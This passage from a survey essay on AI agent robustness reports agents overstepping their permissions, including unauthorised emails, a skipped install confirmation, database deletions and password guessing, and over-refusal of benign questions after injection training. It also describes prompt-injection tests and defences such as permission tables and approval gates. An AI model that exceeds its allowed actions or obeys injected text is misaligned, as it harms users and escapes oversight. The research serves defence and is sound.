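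If all the errors lie beyond a flat boundary, only movement towards that boundary can cause one. Noise spreads over 150,528 directions and moves the image by only about *s* in any one of them, so if it crosses the boundary 1% of the time, the boundary must be 2.33*s* away. The attacker puts the whole change into the direction of the boundary. According to the theorem, the errors can't be further away with any other shape of boundary at the same error rate.

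The theorem covers distances from noisy images, but attackers usually start from a clean one. For a clean image, the formula is exact only if the boundary is flat. Ford and colleagues therefore measured the distances for real classifiers, and for most images they were close to the formula's predictions. In one example, noise of size 0.08 made the classifier label a panda "miniature poodle" once in a thousand tries. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. A search that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

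### Why text is different

This is only an analogy for language models, because text is discrete. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but the smallest change to a text replaces, adds or removes a whole token. Researchers also haven't agreed on how to measure the distance between two orders of a list, or how to compare a typo with a paraphrase. The model does convert text into long lists of numbers, and researchers can add noise to those, but the changed numbers may not correspond to any text that someone could write.

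A simpler argument does work for text. Eight products can be listed in 40,320 orders. If 1% of those orders mislead an agent, an attacker who tests orders at random will need about 100 tries on average to find one. Anyone who controls the order can therefore deliberately cause a failure that would otherwise happen by chance.

An agent that ignores harmless details may still be vulnerable to attack. Shuffling products will never produce a sentence telling the agent to send its user's passwords to a stranger, so an agent could be completely indifferent to product order and still obey such a sentence.

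### Learned shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) offers a broader explanation that does not depend on geometry. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. The researchers trained a network to tell stars from moons on pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons always at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on similar pictures, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were in other places, because it had learned the locations instead of the shapes.

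Larger systems have made similar mistakes. One network recognised cows on grass but not in unusual places such as a beach. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by identifying the hospital from details such as a metal marker on the scan. These failures happened without an attacker, but someone who knew about the marker could use it to change a diagnosis.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that shortcuts explain attacks on image classifiers "at least partly". The attacker's tiny changes alter patterns that people can't see but that predicted the right label in training. Shortcuts could also explain attacks on an agent that has learned to trust words such as "recommended by experts", and those words would then help dishonest sellers as well as honest ones.

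The problem with this explanation is that it fits almost any failure after the fact. To show that a colon in a prompt misleads a model through a shortcut, researchers would have to find out what the colon predicted in the training data. The explanation also covers so many different rules that two failures can both come from shortcuts and have nothing else in common.

### Why rewording changes an answer

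Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, look for the cause inside the model. At each layer, a language model represents the prompt so far as a list of numbers, called a hidden state. Let **h**₀ and **h**₁ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and let π be the probability of the correct next token. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the model as a straight line near **h**₀, gives

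log π(**h**₁) − log π(**h**₀) ≈ **g** · (**h**₁ − **h**₀)

where **g** is the gradient, a list showing how quickly log π changes as each number in **h**₀ changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the right-hand side is at most

‖**g**‖ × ‖**h**₁ − **h**₀‖

so in this approximation rewording has little effect if the model responds weakly to changes in the hidden state, or if the two prompts have nearly the same hidden state.

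Liu and Chu found that the hidden states of prompts with the same meaning moved apart. In Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, the distance between them grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. An image classifier they tested mostly did the opposite and drew images of the same class together. In another small model, typos moved the hidden state furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, then paraphrases. This fits the Brittlebench results, in which typos and similar changes did more damage than paraphrases.

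The evidence is weaker than it first appears. A high upper limit allows a large change in the answer but does not cause one, and the straight-line approximation may be poor for states that are far apart. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven, because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's lists to a length of one, so no two could be more than 2 apart. They did not do this for the language model, since a distance of 70 would then be impossible, so some of the growth may just reflect larger numbers in later layers. Their best evidence is an experiment in which forcing the two hidden states to be equal at a chosen layer consistently reduced prompt sensitivity. None of the models had more than 4 billion parameters.

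The same formula also describes some attacks. Tamber and colleagues explain that methods such as HotFlip use the gradient to choose which tokens to replace. This favours changes along **g**, where they have the most effect. In a space of 3,000 dimensions, a change in a random direction typically has about 1/55 of the effect of an equally long change along the gradient (√3,000 ≈ 55). Ford and colleagues make the same kind of argument about noise. But a real paraphrase does not move the hidden state in a random direction, and an attacker can only use tokens that exist, so the actual difference may be much smaller.

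### Where position bias comes from

Most language models use causal masking, so each token can draw information only from itself and earlier tokens. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, this masking favours the start of the text more strongly with every layer.

A three-token example shows why. Suppose each token takes an equal average of itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the first token still contains only itself, the second is half first and half second, and the third is an equal mixture of all three. In the second layer, the third token averages these three results, so the first token's share of it rises from a third to (1 + ½ + ⅓)/3, or 61%.

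| Share of the final token's content | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Two layers, with half of each token carried forward unchanged | 32% | 24% | 44% |

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives a general formula for long texts. With *H* layers of equal averaging, the influence of a token at position *x*, measured from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, is

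(ln(1/*x*))^(*H*−1) / (*H* − 1)!

With one layer, a token has the same influence wherever it appears. With two, a token a tenth of the way through the input has about 22 times the influence of one nine tenths of the way through. No training is involved, so a model could have this bias toward early tokens before it has learned anything.

Two other parts of the design favour the end of the text. Residual connections carry each token's own content forward from layer to layer, as in the last row of the table. Many position encodings, which mark where each token is in the text, also strengthen the influence of nearby tokens. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) combine all three effects and often predict a U-shape, in which the start and the end have more influence than the middle. They compared their predictions with the measured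 influence of tokens in 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average error was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for an account without residual connections.

Training also affects which positions a model favors. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find an item in a sequence, and the networks did worst on items in the middle only when the right answers in the training data were at the start or the end. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) similarly links the preference for recent items to what training demands. It found no preference for early items in T5, whose encoder reads in both directions.

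These accounts explain why position can matter, but they don't predict which option an agent will choose. Different models favoured different positions in the same list of products, and causal masking alone can't explain that difference if all the models use it. It also can't explain a preference for the letter "A" that persists when the letter changes position.

An attacker can exploit position bias, but position alone does not make an agent obey a hidden instruction. The agent must also treat the text as a command it should follow, which is a different mistake.

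### The case for separate weaknesses

Filters for prompt injection depend on familiar attack phrases, which harmless features lack. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, show how strongly the filters depend on these phrases. They wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in one clause. One version falsely claimed that the user's assistant was already authorised to reply, and the other made a neutral request. Two filters from Meta scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The filters saw only the emails, not the user's instructions, so they could not check the claims.

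The researchers then gave the emails, along with a tool for sending email, to LLaMA-3.3-70B and SecAlign-70B, a version of LLaMA trained to resist prompt injection. The user had asked only for a summary or something similar, so the models were not supposed to reply to the emails. A separate test used 4,300 emails containing injections written by people.

| Emails sent without permission | LLaMA-3.3-70B | SecAlign-70B |
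|---|---|---|
| Email with an explicit injection | 0% | 0% |
| Email falsely claiming authority | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Neutral email | 49.8% | 85.1% |

Both models resisted every explicit attack but often sent unauthorised replies, even when the email made no false claim. However, the tests were not identical, because the models in the injection test had instructions to flag suspicious content, which may have made them more careful. Some of the neutral emails also said that an automatic reply would be fine, which could have influenced the models.

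Unsafe improvisation after an ordinary error may be yet another problem. An agent that guesses passwords after losing access to a file may simply put too much weight on finishing its task. Jha and colleagues found that rewording the request barely changed the rate of meltdowns for most errors, which is hard to explain if sensitivity to wording is the cause.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found similar overreach in tests without an attacker. In one, a colleague's email asked the agent to do a task it was allowed to do and also to write to someone outside the organisation, which it was not allowed to do. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. These agents seem to have misjudged how far their permission extended, so making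 them less sensitive to typos or list order would probably not have helped.

### Does a fix for one carry over to the other?

If there is only one weakness, training a model against attacks should also make it more robust to harmless changes, and vice versa. The evidence from image classifiers is mixed. Ford and colleagues found that training on attacks also reduced errors from noise and blur, and that training on noise gave some protection against attacks. But both kinds of training made the classifiers less accurate on images with fog or altered contrast. On the most severe contrast changes, the classifier trained on attacks was 55% accurate, compared with 85% for an ordinary one.

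Tamber and colleagues came closest to testing this on text. They trained scoring models in several ways, then attacked each one with typos, token swaps and inserted sentences. Training a model to give paraphrases similar scores, which is meant to prevent errors caused by harmless rewording, added only limited robustness to attacks. Resistance to token swaps did not reliably protect models against inserted content. Combining several kinds of training against attacks worked better than using one. These models only score texts, so agents might behave differently.

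Training a model to resist attacks can make it newly sensitive to the order of a prompt's contents. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. An ordinary Llama-3 model refused to answer the second question 4% of the time. After a common form of training against prompt injection, it refused the second question 90% of the time but the first only 6%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the training data, where attacks usually come late in the prompt, so the model learns to reject whatever comes late. Part of the effect may be closer to what the training was meant to teach, since an injected instruction is often an extra task added after the real one.

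This result is evidence against a shared remedy, but it fits Geirhos and colleagues' account very well, because the model learned position as a shortcut for recognising attacks. Both problems could still have the same cause, which is that training rewards any feature that happens to predict the right answer, even if fixing one makes the other worse.

Training methods developed against attacks can be adapted to harmless changes in wording, even where protection against attacks does not itself carry over. In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) adapted a method that other researchers had developed against attacks. It disturbs a model's hidden states during training and teaches the model to answer well anyway. Fu and Barez limited the disturbances to ones that should preserve meaning, and the models' results on their worst paraphrases improved by 0.5 to 4 percentage points.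 They did not test whether the original method, without this limit, would also improve how models handle paraphrases.

### Does robustness to one predict robustness to the other?

A more direct test would measure many models on both harmless changes and attacks, and check whether the same models do badly on both. No published study appears to have done this for harmless changes and prompt injection. Researchers usually treat the two as separate subjects. For example, *Prompt Injection as an Emerging Threat* (2025) distinguishes changes in wording from changes in what the model is told to do. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists attacks and prompt variation as separate dimensions of robustness.

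The experiments that come closest to testing this use attacks made of harmless features. In Yang and colleagues' test with added icons, the four agents ranked in the same order whether the icons were random or chosen to mislead. Two rankings of four agents would match by chance only one time in 24. But a generally better agent would probably do better in both conditions, which could explain the match. Attacks built from ordinary icons are also the kind most likely to exploit the same weakness, so the result may not apply to other attacks.

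An agent can be robust to one kind of harmless change and not to another. Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents recovered reliably from tool errors and timeouts, but their robustness to rephrased instructions varied widely. Rephrasing did little harm to most leading models in airline customer service, where only a few sequences of actions are valid, but it made several models do much worse on more open-ended tasks. If an agent's reaction to one harmless change doesn't reliably predict its reaction to another, it is unlikely to predict how the agent handles a hidden command.

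The answer therefore seems to depend on the attack. An attacker who reorders a list or picks the most persuasive true sentence exploits the same weakness that causes accidental failures, because the agent would have responded the same way if that order or sentence had appeared by chance. A hidden instruction mainly exploits the agent's failure to judge who may give it orders. A study could test this distinction by comparing models of similar general ability. If the distinction is right, the models most easily swayed by a random list order should also be the easiest to manipulate by choosing the order, but not necessarily the most likely to obey a hidden instruction.

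## Do stronger models or specific fixes remove the problem?

Sensitivity to incidental features might disappear on its own as models improve. If it does not, developers can try to remove it by changing the prompt, the training or the model's design. They can also leave it in place and restrict what the agent can do.

### Fifty open models

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 50 open models on multiple-choice questions, using five prompt templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. They checked whether the answer changed and measured changes in how the model combined the words of the question.

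Let *v* be the log-odds that a model gives to the right answer. The researchers mask some of the words and record how *v* changes. For two words, such as "green" and "hand", the interaction is

*I* = *v*(both words) − *v*("green" only) − *v*("hand" only) + *v*(neither)

It is large if the two words together mean something that they do not mean separately, as in "a green hand", an idiom for a beginner. Larger sets of words have similar formulas, and all the interactions together add up to the model's score. The researchers rescale the interactions to a maximum size of 1, keep those above 0.1 under at least one template, and calculate how much each one changes between two templates:

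change = |*I*₁ − *I*₂| / ((|*I*₁| + |*I*₂|)/2)

The result is 0 if the interaction stays the same and 2 if it reverses direction. In one example, a model had to say which of four animals does not lay eggs. Replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS" in the template made it switch from the right answer to a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.62 to 0.61, which gives a result of about 0.03. The interaction among "not", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06, which gives the maximum of 2.

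The average change ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. It was smaller for larger models and for models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Dense models, which use all their parameters for every input, were more stable than mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them. Adding worked examples to the prompt also helped, and most of the improvement usually came from the first example.

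Even the best score, 1.27, is high. If two interactions have the same direction and differ by that much on this scale, one is about 4.5 times as large as the other. The four factors also helped mainly with interactions among a few words, which were already the most stable, and hardly improved interactions among many words.

The measure probably exaggerates what a user would notice, because most of the interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. But models with lower scores tended to answer more consistently, so the ranking is informative.

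### Stronger and newer models

The strongest commercial models are still sensitive to some changes. In Brittlebench, typos lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Rewording changed Claude Opus 4.7's ratings of summaries, and positive or negative framing changed GPT-5's advice.

The newest models answer easy questions consistently. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* tested 16 leading models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, and collected 60 answers per question across three framings. Every model took a single position on at least 17 of the 20 questions, and half did so on all 20. But most of the questions, such as whether lightning can strike the same place twice, had well-known answers, so the results are weak evidence of how models would choose between two similar hotels.

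Order effects have also become small in many recent models, but not all. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-5 mini leaned 15.8 points towards the option listed first when it restated its answer freely, but 23.3 points towards the option listed last when it had to reply yes or no.

*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, November 2026) reports much larger effects. A decision model is a fast model that reads a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option, which developers use to route documents or choose an agent's next tool. The researchers tested ten of these models and counted a question as right only if the model answered it correctly in every order tested. On a set of hard knowledge questions, the models' accuracy by this standard was between 13.5% and 64.2% lower than their average accuracy. Size helped only a little,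 since the drop was about 3 points smaller for a model with 27 billion parameters than for one with 2.2 billion.

The loss grew with the number of options. For OpenAI's Decisions API, it was 2.2% with 4 options and 55.8% with 151. Part of this increase comes from the test itself, because the researchers tried as many orders as there were options. A model with an independent 1% chance of error in each order would get all 4 orders right 96% of the time but all 151 right only 22%.

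Comparing pairs of orders avoids this problem. By the tenth step of web tasks, the most robust of the ten models had taken different paths in 46.6% of pairs, and the other nine had each done so in more than 50%.

### Consistent and variable errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models make the same mistakes each time or different ones. The study, led by researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, splits a model's error into two parts:

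error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's typical answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that typical answer. The researchers define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error, so 0 means the mistakes are entirely consistent.

An incidental feature can contribute to either variance or bias. If an agent always books the first hotel listed, its mistakes look like variance when the website shuffles the list, and like bias when the list stays the same, because the agent then makes the same mistake every time.

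The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repair and safety tests, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The share of a model's error that came from variance grew as the model reasoned more or took more actions. This held even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy.

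*An Investigation of Model Coherence* disputes the result about size. In the multiple-choice tests behind it, error-incoherence is approximately

(1 − *m*) / (1 − *g*)

where *m* is the share of answers that match the model's most common answer, and *g* is the share that are right. Suppose one model gives the right answer eight times out of nine, and another gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine and the right one once. Each departs from its usual answer once, so they are equally consistent in the ordinary sense. But the first scores (1/9)/(1/9) = 1, the maximum, and the second scores (1/9)/(8/9) = 0.125.

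The measure can therefore rise just because a model becomes more accurate. The paper reanalysed the original data with four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general knowledge questions, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of three model families.

This objection is convincing against the claim that larger models are less consistent, but it weakens the finding about longer reasoning less. Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longest, so the flaw should have lowered error-incoherence on those questions, but error-incoherence rose.

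### Two years of agents

Rabanser and colleagues measured agents' consistency more directly. They ran each task five times and scored consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04. One that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, so the measure separates consistency from accuracy.

The 15 models tested date from early 2024 to mid-2026 and include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and the quality of the agents' confidence estimates, improved only slightly. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a summary of the study, suggests this may be because larger models have more ways to solve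 a task.

These results can fit with the evidence that larger models answer multiple-choice questions more consistently, because small differences grow over an agent's run. But the study used only one agent program for each set of tasks, and another might give different results.

More reasoning does not solve everything either. In the study by Jha and colleagues, it did not reduce meltdowns after ordinary errors.

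### Averaging over shuffled orders

The order of the options is an obvious target for a specific fix. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026), reordering them lowered the average consistency of four open models to 0.41, while changing the labels or the format left it at about 0.80.

One remedy is to ask the model about the same options in several orders and average its answers. Suppose a model gives hotel A a 70% probability when A comes first and 40% when B comes first. The average is 55%, so the agent picks A whichever order the website uses. Two options have only two orders, so averaging over both removes the effect of order completely, but it doubles the number of model calls.

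Eight options can be ordered in 40,320 ways. At a hypothetical 10 cents per run, averaging the results over every order would cost $4,032, compared with 20 cents for two options. Rotating the list so that each of the eight options appears once in each place takes only eight runs, or 80 cents. But rotation keeps most neighbours together, so the result can still depend on the original order. On questions with ten options, Liu and colleagues found that ten rotations left slightly more order sensitivity than eight random orders.

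Averaging an agent's choices over different list orders cannot create a preference if the agent has none. If the agent always picks the first option and each hotel is listed first equally often, every hotel gets the same number of votes. The tie at least shows that the agent has no basis for choosing, and the software could then ask the user.

Averaging several answers works for decisions, such as which hotel to book, but not for most actions, such as making the booking. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging reduced variance roughly in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. They consider the method impractical for agents acting in the world, because an agent usually can't return to an earlier state and try again.

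### Models that ignore order by design

Liu and colleagues compared eight kinds of fix on the same small decision model. The table shows results for the main fixes, averaged over seven sets of questions. The loss is average accuracy minus worst-case accuracy, in percentage points.

| Method | Average accuracy | Loss in the worst case | Tokens used per question, relative to no fix |
|---|---|---|---|
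| No fix | 67.9% | 10.4 | 1 |
| PriDe | 67.9% | 12.5 | 1 |
| Training on shuffled orders (four passes through the data) | 67.7% | 9.5 | 1 |
| Averaging over 2 random orders | 68.3% | 7.0 | 2 |
| Averaging over 8 random orders | 68.7% | 3.5 | 8 |
| Making a shortlist, then averaging over its rotations | 68.5% | 0 | 14 to 32 |
| Reading each option without the question | 60.5% | 0 | 1 |
| Tree attention | 67.9% | 0 | 1 |

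PriDe made matters worse on average, mostly on the smaller sets of questions, where its estimate of the bias was probably noisy. It also applies the same correction to every question, but Liu and colleagues think most of this model's sensitivity varied from question to question.

*Tree attention* gives the best balance. It changes which parts of the text the model can use at each point:

1. The tokens of each option can draw on the question and on earlier tokens of the same option, but not on the other options.
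2. Every option starts at the same position number, so the model has no information about which came first.
3. A final token draws on the question and all the options, and the model uses it to score each one.

Each option therefore has the same internal representation regardless of the order in which the options appear. Each training step took about 20% longer. Applying the method to an already trained model without retraining it lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points. Response times stayed about the same on short questions, but the median rose from 413 to 598 milliseconds on long documents.

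With tree attention, the model's mistakes no longer depended on the order of the options, but average accuracy did not rise, so it made about as many mistakes as before. The method also needs software that marks where each option begins and ends. A list of tools can include these marks, but a screenshot of a shop doesn't, and neither do offers that arrive one at a time.

### Training on varied prompts

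For wording, the equivalent of shuffling is to train a model on many phrasings of each request. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis by Frederic Sadrieh, tested this on four models and found that training on one phrasing partly interferes with training on another. During training, each example produces a gradient, which indicates how to adjust every parameter. For 57% of the parameters, the gradients from at least two phrasings had opposite signs. Averaging the gradients, as ordinary training does, cancelled about a fifth of their size.

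Sadrieh adapted two existing methods for merging separately trained models. One drops the smallest adjustments, finds the majority direction for each parameter, and averages only the adjustments in that direction. If three phrasings produce adjustments of +3, +2 and −1 to a parameter, the ordinary average is about 1.3. The majority direction is positive, so the adapted method averages +3 and +2 to get 2.5.

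When Sadrieh retrained all of a model's parameters, the two methods nearly halved the variance between phrasings of the same example, with little loss of accuracy. Simply mixing in more phrasings raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce this variance. Methods that penalised a model for answering two phrasings differently did not reliably reduce it either, because their gains did not carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

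The thesis also explains why searching for one good prompt has limited value. On average, 54% of the variability came from the combination of a phrasing and a particular example, and a single phrasing was rarely the best or worst for all examples. As with PriDe, a correction that is the same for every question can't remove an effect that differs between questions.

Training can also make a model less consistent. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* examined versions of GPT-4.1, each trained on one narrow kind of material. One version, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible accounts of itself when asked 20 times who it was. For two versions trained on politically slanted answers about economics, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data restored normal consistency. Data meant to improve robustness would be less unusual, but developers would still need to check how training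 on it affects other tasks.

### Telling the model what to ignore

The easiest fix is to tell the model to ignore the misleading feature, but this doesn't always work well. When Allouah and colleagues told three shopping agents to ignore a product's position, most of the bias remained in two of them. Developers also have to know about a feature before they can tell the model to ignore it.

Worked examples do not have this limitation. In Qin and colleagues' tests, a single example considerably reduced sensitivity to the template, even though the example did not mention the template. Examples make each prompt longer, and which ones are chosen can also affect the answer.

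### Limits enforced by software

Software can restrict what an agent does without making it less sensitive to harmless details. In the laboratory incident that Cuadros and Maiga analysed, a separate program could have held the agent's command until the head of the laboratory approved that exact installation. The check has to be outside the agent's control, unlike the installer's own request for confirmation, which the agent skipped.

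Software can also store an earlier refusal as a rule. The laboratory's agent had the order to stand down only as one message among many. Stored as a rule, the order would block the tool until the head lifted it, even if the agent read another enthusiastic article. The software would have to recognise the tool under other names, and someone would have to delete the rule when it was out of date.

These limits make an agent less useful. Suppose an agent asks to install something 200 times a month and four of the requests are unwanted. If each request takes half a minute to review, the user spends 100 minutes a month to stop four installations, and may start approving requests without reading them.

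Agents are poor at recognizing their own failures, so it is risky to have them ask for approval only when they are unsure, though that would be more convenient. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. On customer service tasks, most models' ratings identified failures no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. For now, it seems safer to require approval for certain kinds of action, such as deletions and installations, however confident the agent is.

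A block is also an obstacle, and the meltdown study showed that obstacles can trigger unsafe behaviour. A limit should therefore come with a permitted way to ask for help. In Chen and colleagues' tests, providing one made unsafe requests much rarer.

For some actions, a delay may be better than a block. Railway's 48-hour wait before deletions gives customers time to reverse a mistake, but it also delays deletions they want.

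### Do defences against attacks help when there is no attack?

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, developed several defences for agents that use the Model Context Protocol. One gives each session a table of permitted tool calls and signs messages cryptographically to detect tampering. Another runs the agent's code in an isolated environment. In 847 test scenarios, the defences together cut the average success rate of attacks from 53.7% to 12.4%.

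Maloyan measured the defences only against attacks, but how they work suggests which ones would help with accidents. The table below applies three common kinds of defence to failures described earlier.

| Failure | Filter for hostile text | Signature on tool calls | Table of permitted calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a worse hotel because it is listed first | No help | No help | No help, because the agent may book hotels |
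| Installing a tool after reading an article | No help | No help | Helps if the table excludes installation |
| Deleting a live database with a token found in a file | No help | No help | Helps if the agent has no other way to send the request |

A filter for malicious content won't catch anything in an ordinary list or article. A signature can confirm that a command hasn't been altered, but the command will be correctly signed even if the agent's decision was bad. Training a model to resist injected instructions doesn't solve the problem either, and Li and colleagues found that it can make the model sensitive to order in a new way.

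The table of permitted calls can help because it does not depend on why the agent wants to act. But it has to be specific, because an agent with permission to use a command line can install software or send a deletion request without any other tool. Isolation has a similar weakness, since it protects the user's computer but not a database the agent can still reach over the internet.

The signature and table add less than 0.1 milliseconds to each call, but the table makes the agent less useful whenever it blocks something the user wanted. Researchers could repeat the meltdown experiments with and without the table, and count the harmful actions it prevents and the legitimate tasks it stops.

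## What would a threat model without an attacker contain?

Security engineers usually build a threat model around an imagined adversary. They write down the adversary's identity, goals, access to the system, and available time or money. For an agent that deploys software, the adversary might be a thief who wants customers' card numbers, can send email to the company but can't log in to its servers, and will try a few thousand messages before giving up.

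These entries are useful because they let the engineer ignore some risks. If the thief can't write to the server logs, the engineer can treat the logs as safe. If the thief can make only a few thousand attempts, a defence that fails once in a billion attempts is good enough.

Without an attacker, all four entries are empty. The order of lines in a log can mislead an agent even if no outsider can edit the log. Nobody has chosen a goal, so the engineer can't limit the list of consequences to those that someone would benefit from. There is also no budget to limit the number of attempts, because every ordinary run is another chance for the agent to be misled.

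A security engineer looks for the worst environment that an adversary could produce. Without an adversary, the average failure rate across the environments that occur in use matters first, and even a terrible environment adds little to that average if it almost never occurs.

The model therefore needs entries that describe frequencies instead of intentions.

| Security entry | Replacement | What it asks |
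|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Source of variation | Why does the environment differ from run to run? |
| | Trigger | Which of those differences changes what the agent does? |
| Access | Exposure | In what share of runs does the agent meet the trigger? |
| Budget | Chance of failure given the trigger | How much more often does the agent fail with the trigger than without it? |
| Goal | Consequence | What does a failure damage, and can anyone undo it? |
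| | Correlation across agents | Do many agents fail at the same time? |
| | Chance of detection | Does anyone notice before the damage is permanent? |

An attacker who wants to hit many agents at once, or to stay hidden, will try to arrange it, so a security model can treat both as part of the attacker's goal. When there is no attacker, somebody has to measure how many agents a harmless detail misleads at once and how likely their errors are to go unnoticed.

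### Taxonomies with room for accidents

Several published frameworks include failures without an attacker, but they give less guidance on how to analyse them. *SentinelAgent* (2025), which describes a monitor for groups of agents, names three sources of threat: outside adversaries, flawed system design and language model errors. It assumes that the adversaries have full control over the prompts that users can send. A badly defined role or a misread instruction has no capabilities that a threat model could specify in this way.

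Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), at Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, ran into the same difficulty. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* lists eleven intentional failures and six unintentional ones. For each intentional failure, it records what the attack compromises, how much the attacker has to know about the model, and whether the attacker breaks any access rules. It gives no equivalent details for the unintentional failures, and lists the "type of compromise" for all six as "Safety of the system".

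Their examples are still useful. One is a stop sign that the wind knocked down, which they cite as a more realistic problem for a self-driving car than an attacker tampering with the car's inputs. But they define an unintentional failure as a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome", which fits a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase better than an agent that books the worse of two hotels.

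Microsoft's later work on agents instead divides failures by the kind of damage they do, so accidents appear on both sides. According to *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), security failures damage a system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, while safety failures often harm users or society. The whitepaper itself, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, lists two database accidents under safety. In one, an agent has to add entries to a database that is almost full, and it deletes all the old ones to make room. In the other, a user discussing a single record says "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table. But the whitepaper lists an agent that fires an employee when a manager has only asked for advice under security, although nobody attacked it.

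The seven categories in Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) are mainly about attackers. That is unsurprising, because the evidence came from a year of work by a red team, a group that tests systems by attacking them. One of the new categories is "session context contamination", in which an adversary introduces material early in a session that biases the agent's later reasoning. Cuadros and Maiga suspect that much the same thing happened without an adversary when their laboratory's agent read an enthusiastic article.

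Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls a failure a *mistake* if the AI did not know that its actions would cause harm the developer didn't intend. For example, an agent running a power grid may not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overload it and cause a power cut. Learned biases are harder to classify. The paper uses "know" so broadly that harm from an "instinctive" bias can count as misalignment, and harm from a learned preference for the first option in a list might too.

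### The standard for cars that work as designed

The closest precedent comes from car safety. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, covers vehicles that behave dangerously although nothing has broken and nobody has attacked them. For example, a sensor may misread the surroundings, or an algorithm may react badly to a change in conditions. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats and most ordinary faults, which other standards cover.

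The standard separates a *triggering condition* in the environment from a *functional insufficiency* in the car. In an example from ISO (2022), an automatic emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead, and the car brakes hard on a highway. The triggering condition is whatever led to the misreading, such as an unusual viewing angle. The insufficiency is the system's limited accuracy, and neither is dangerous alone. This distinction is useful for agents because it discourages engineers from blaming the list or the log for a weakness in the model.

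Sudden braking is also harmless on an empty road. ISO therefore distinguishes the dangerous behaviour from the conditions that allow it to do harm, and from the failure of anyone to regain control in time. Similarly, when an agent deletes a folder, the damage depends on what was in the folder and whether someone restores it.

The ISO standard covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse" but not deliberate abuse. An example of such misuse is a driver who turns on a highway function in a city, where the car then misses a stop sign. For an agent, it might be a user who gives it an administrator's password because setting up a narrower account takes too long.

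The comparison with cars has limits. A manufacturer can specify the conditions in which a driving function should operate, such as dry motorways in daylight, but it is much harder to specify every page and message that a browsing agent might read. Drivers also mostly agree on when a car should brake, while people can disagree about which hotel an agent should book.

Hazard analysis starts with the losses to avoid. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies a method from safety engineering that defines a hazard as a system state that leads to a loss under the worst environmental conditions. One of its hazards is an agent sending sensitive data to outsiders, and the corresponding rule is that the agent must not do so. This is a good way to identify the consequences for a threat model because it works even if nobody can guess the trigger, but it does not show how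 often the hazard will occur.

### A deployment agent and its logs

A hypothetical example shows how the entries fit together. A hosting company offers an agent that deploys its customers' software. The agent installs a new version on several servers, reads the log, and then decides whether to finish the release, undo it, or fix something.

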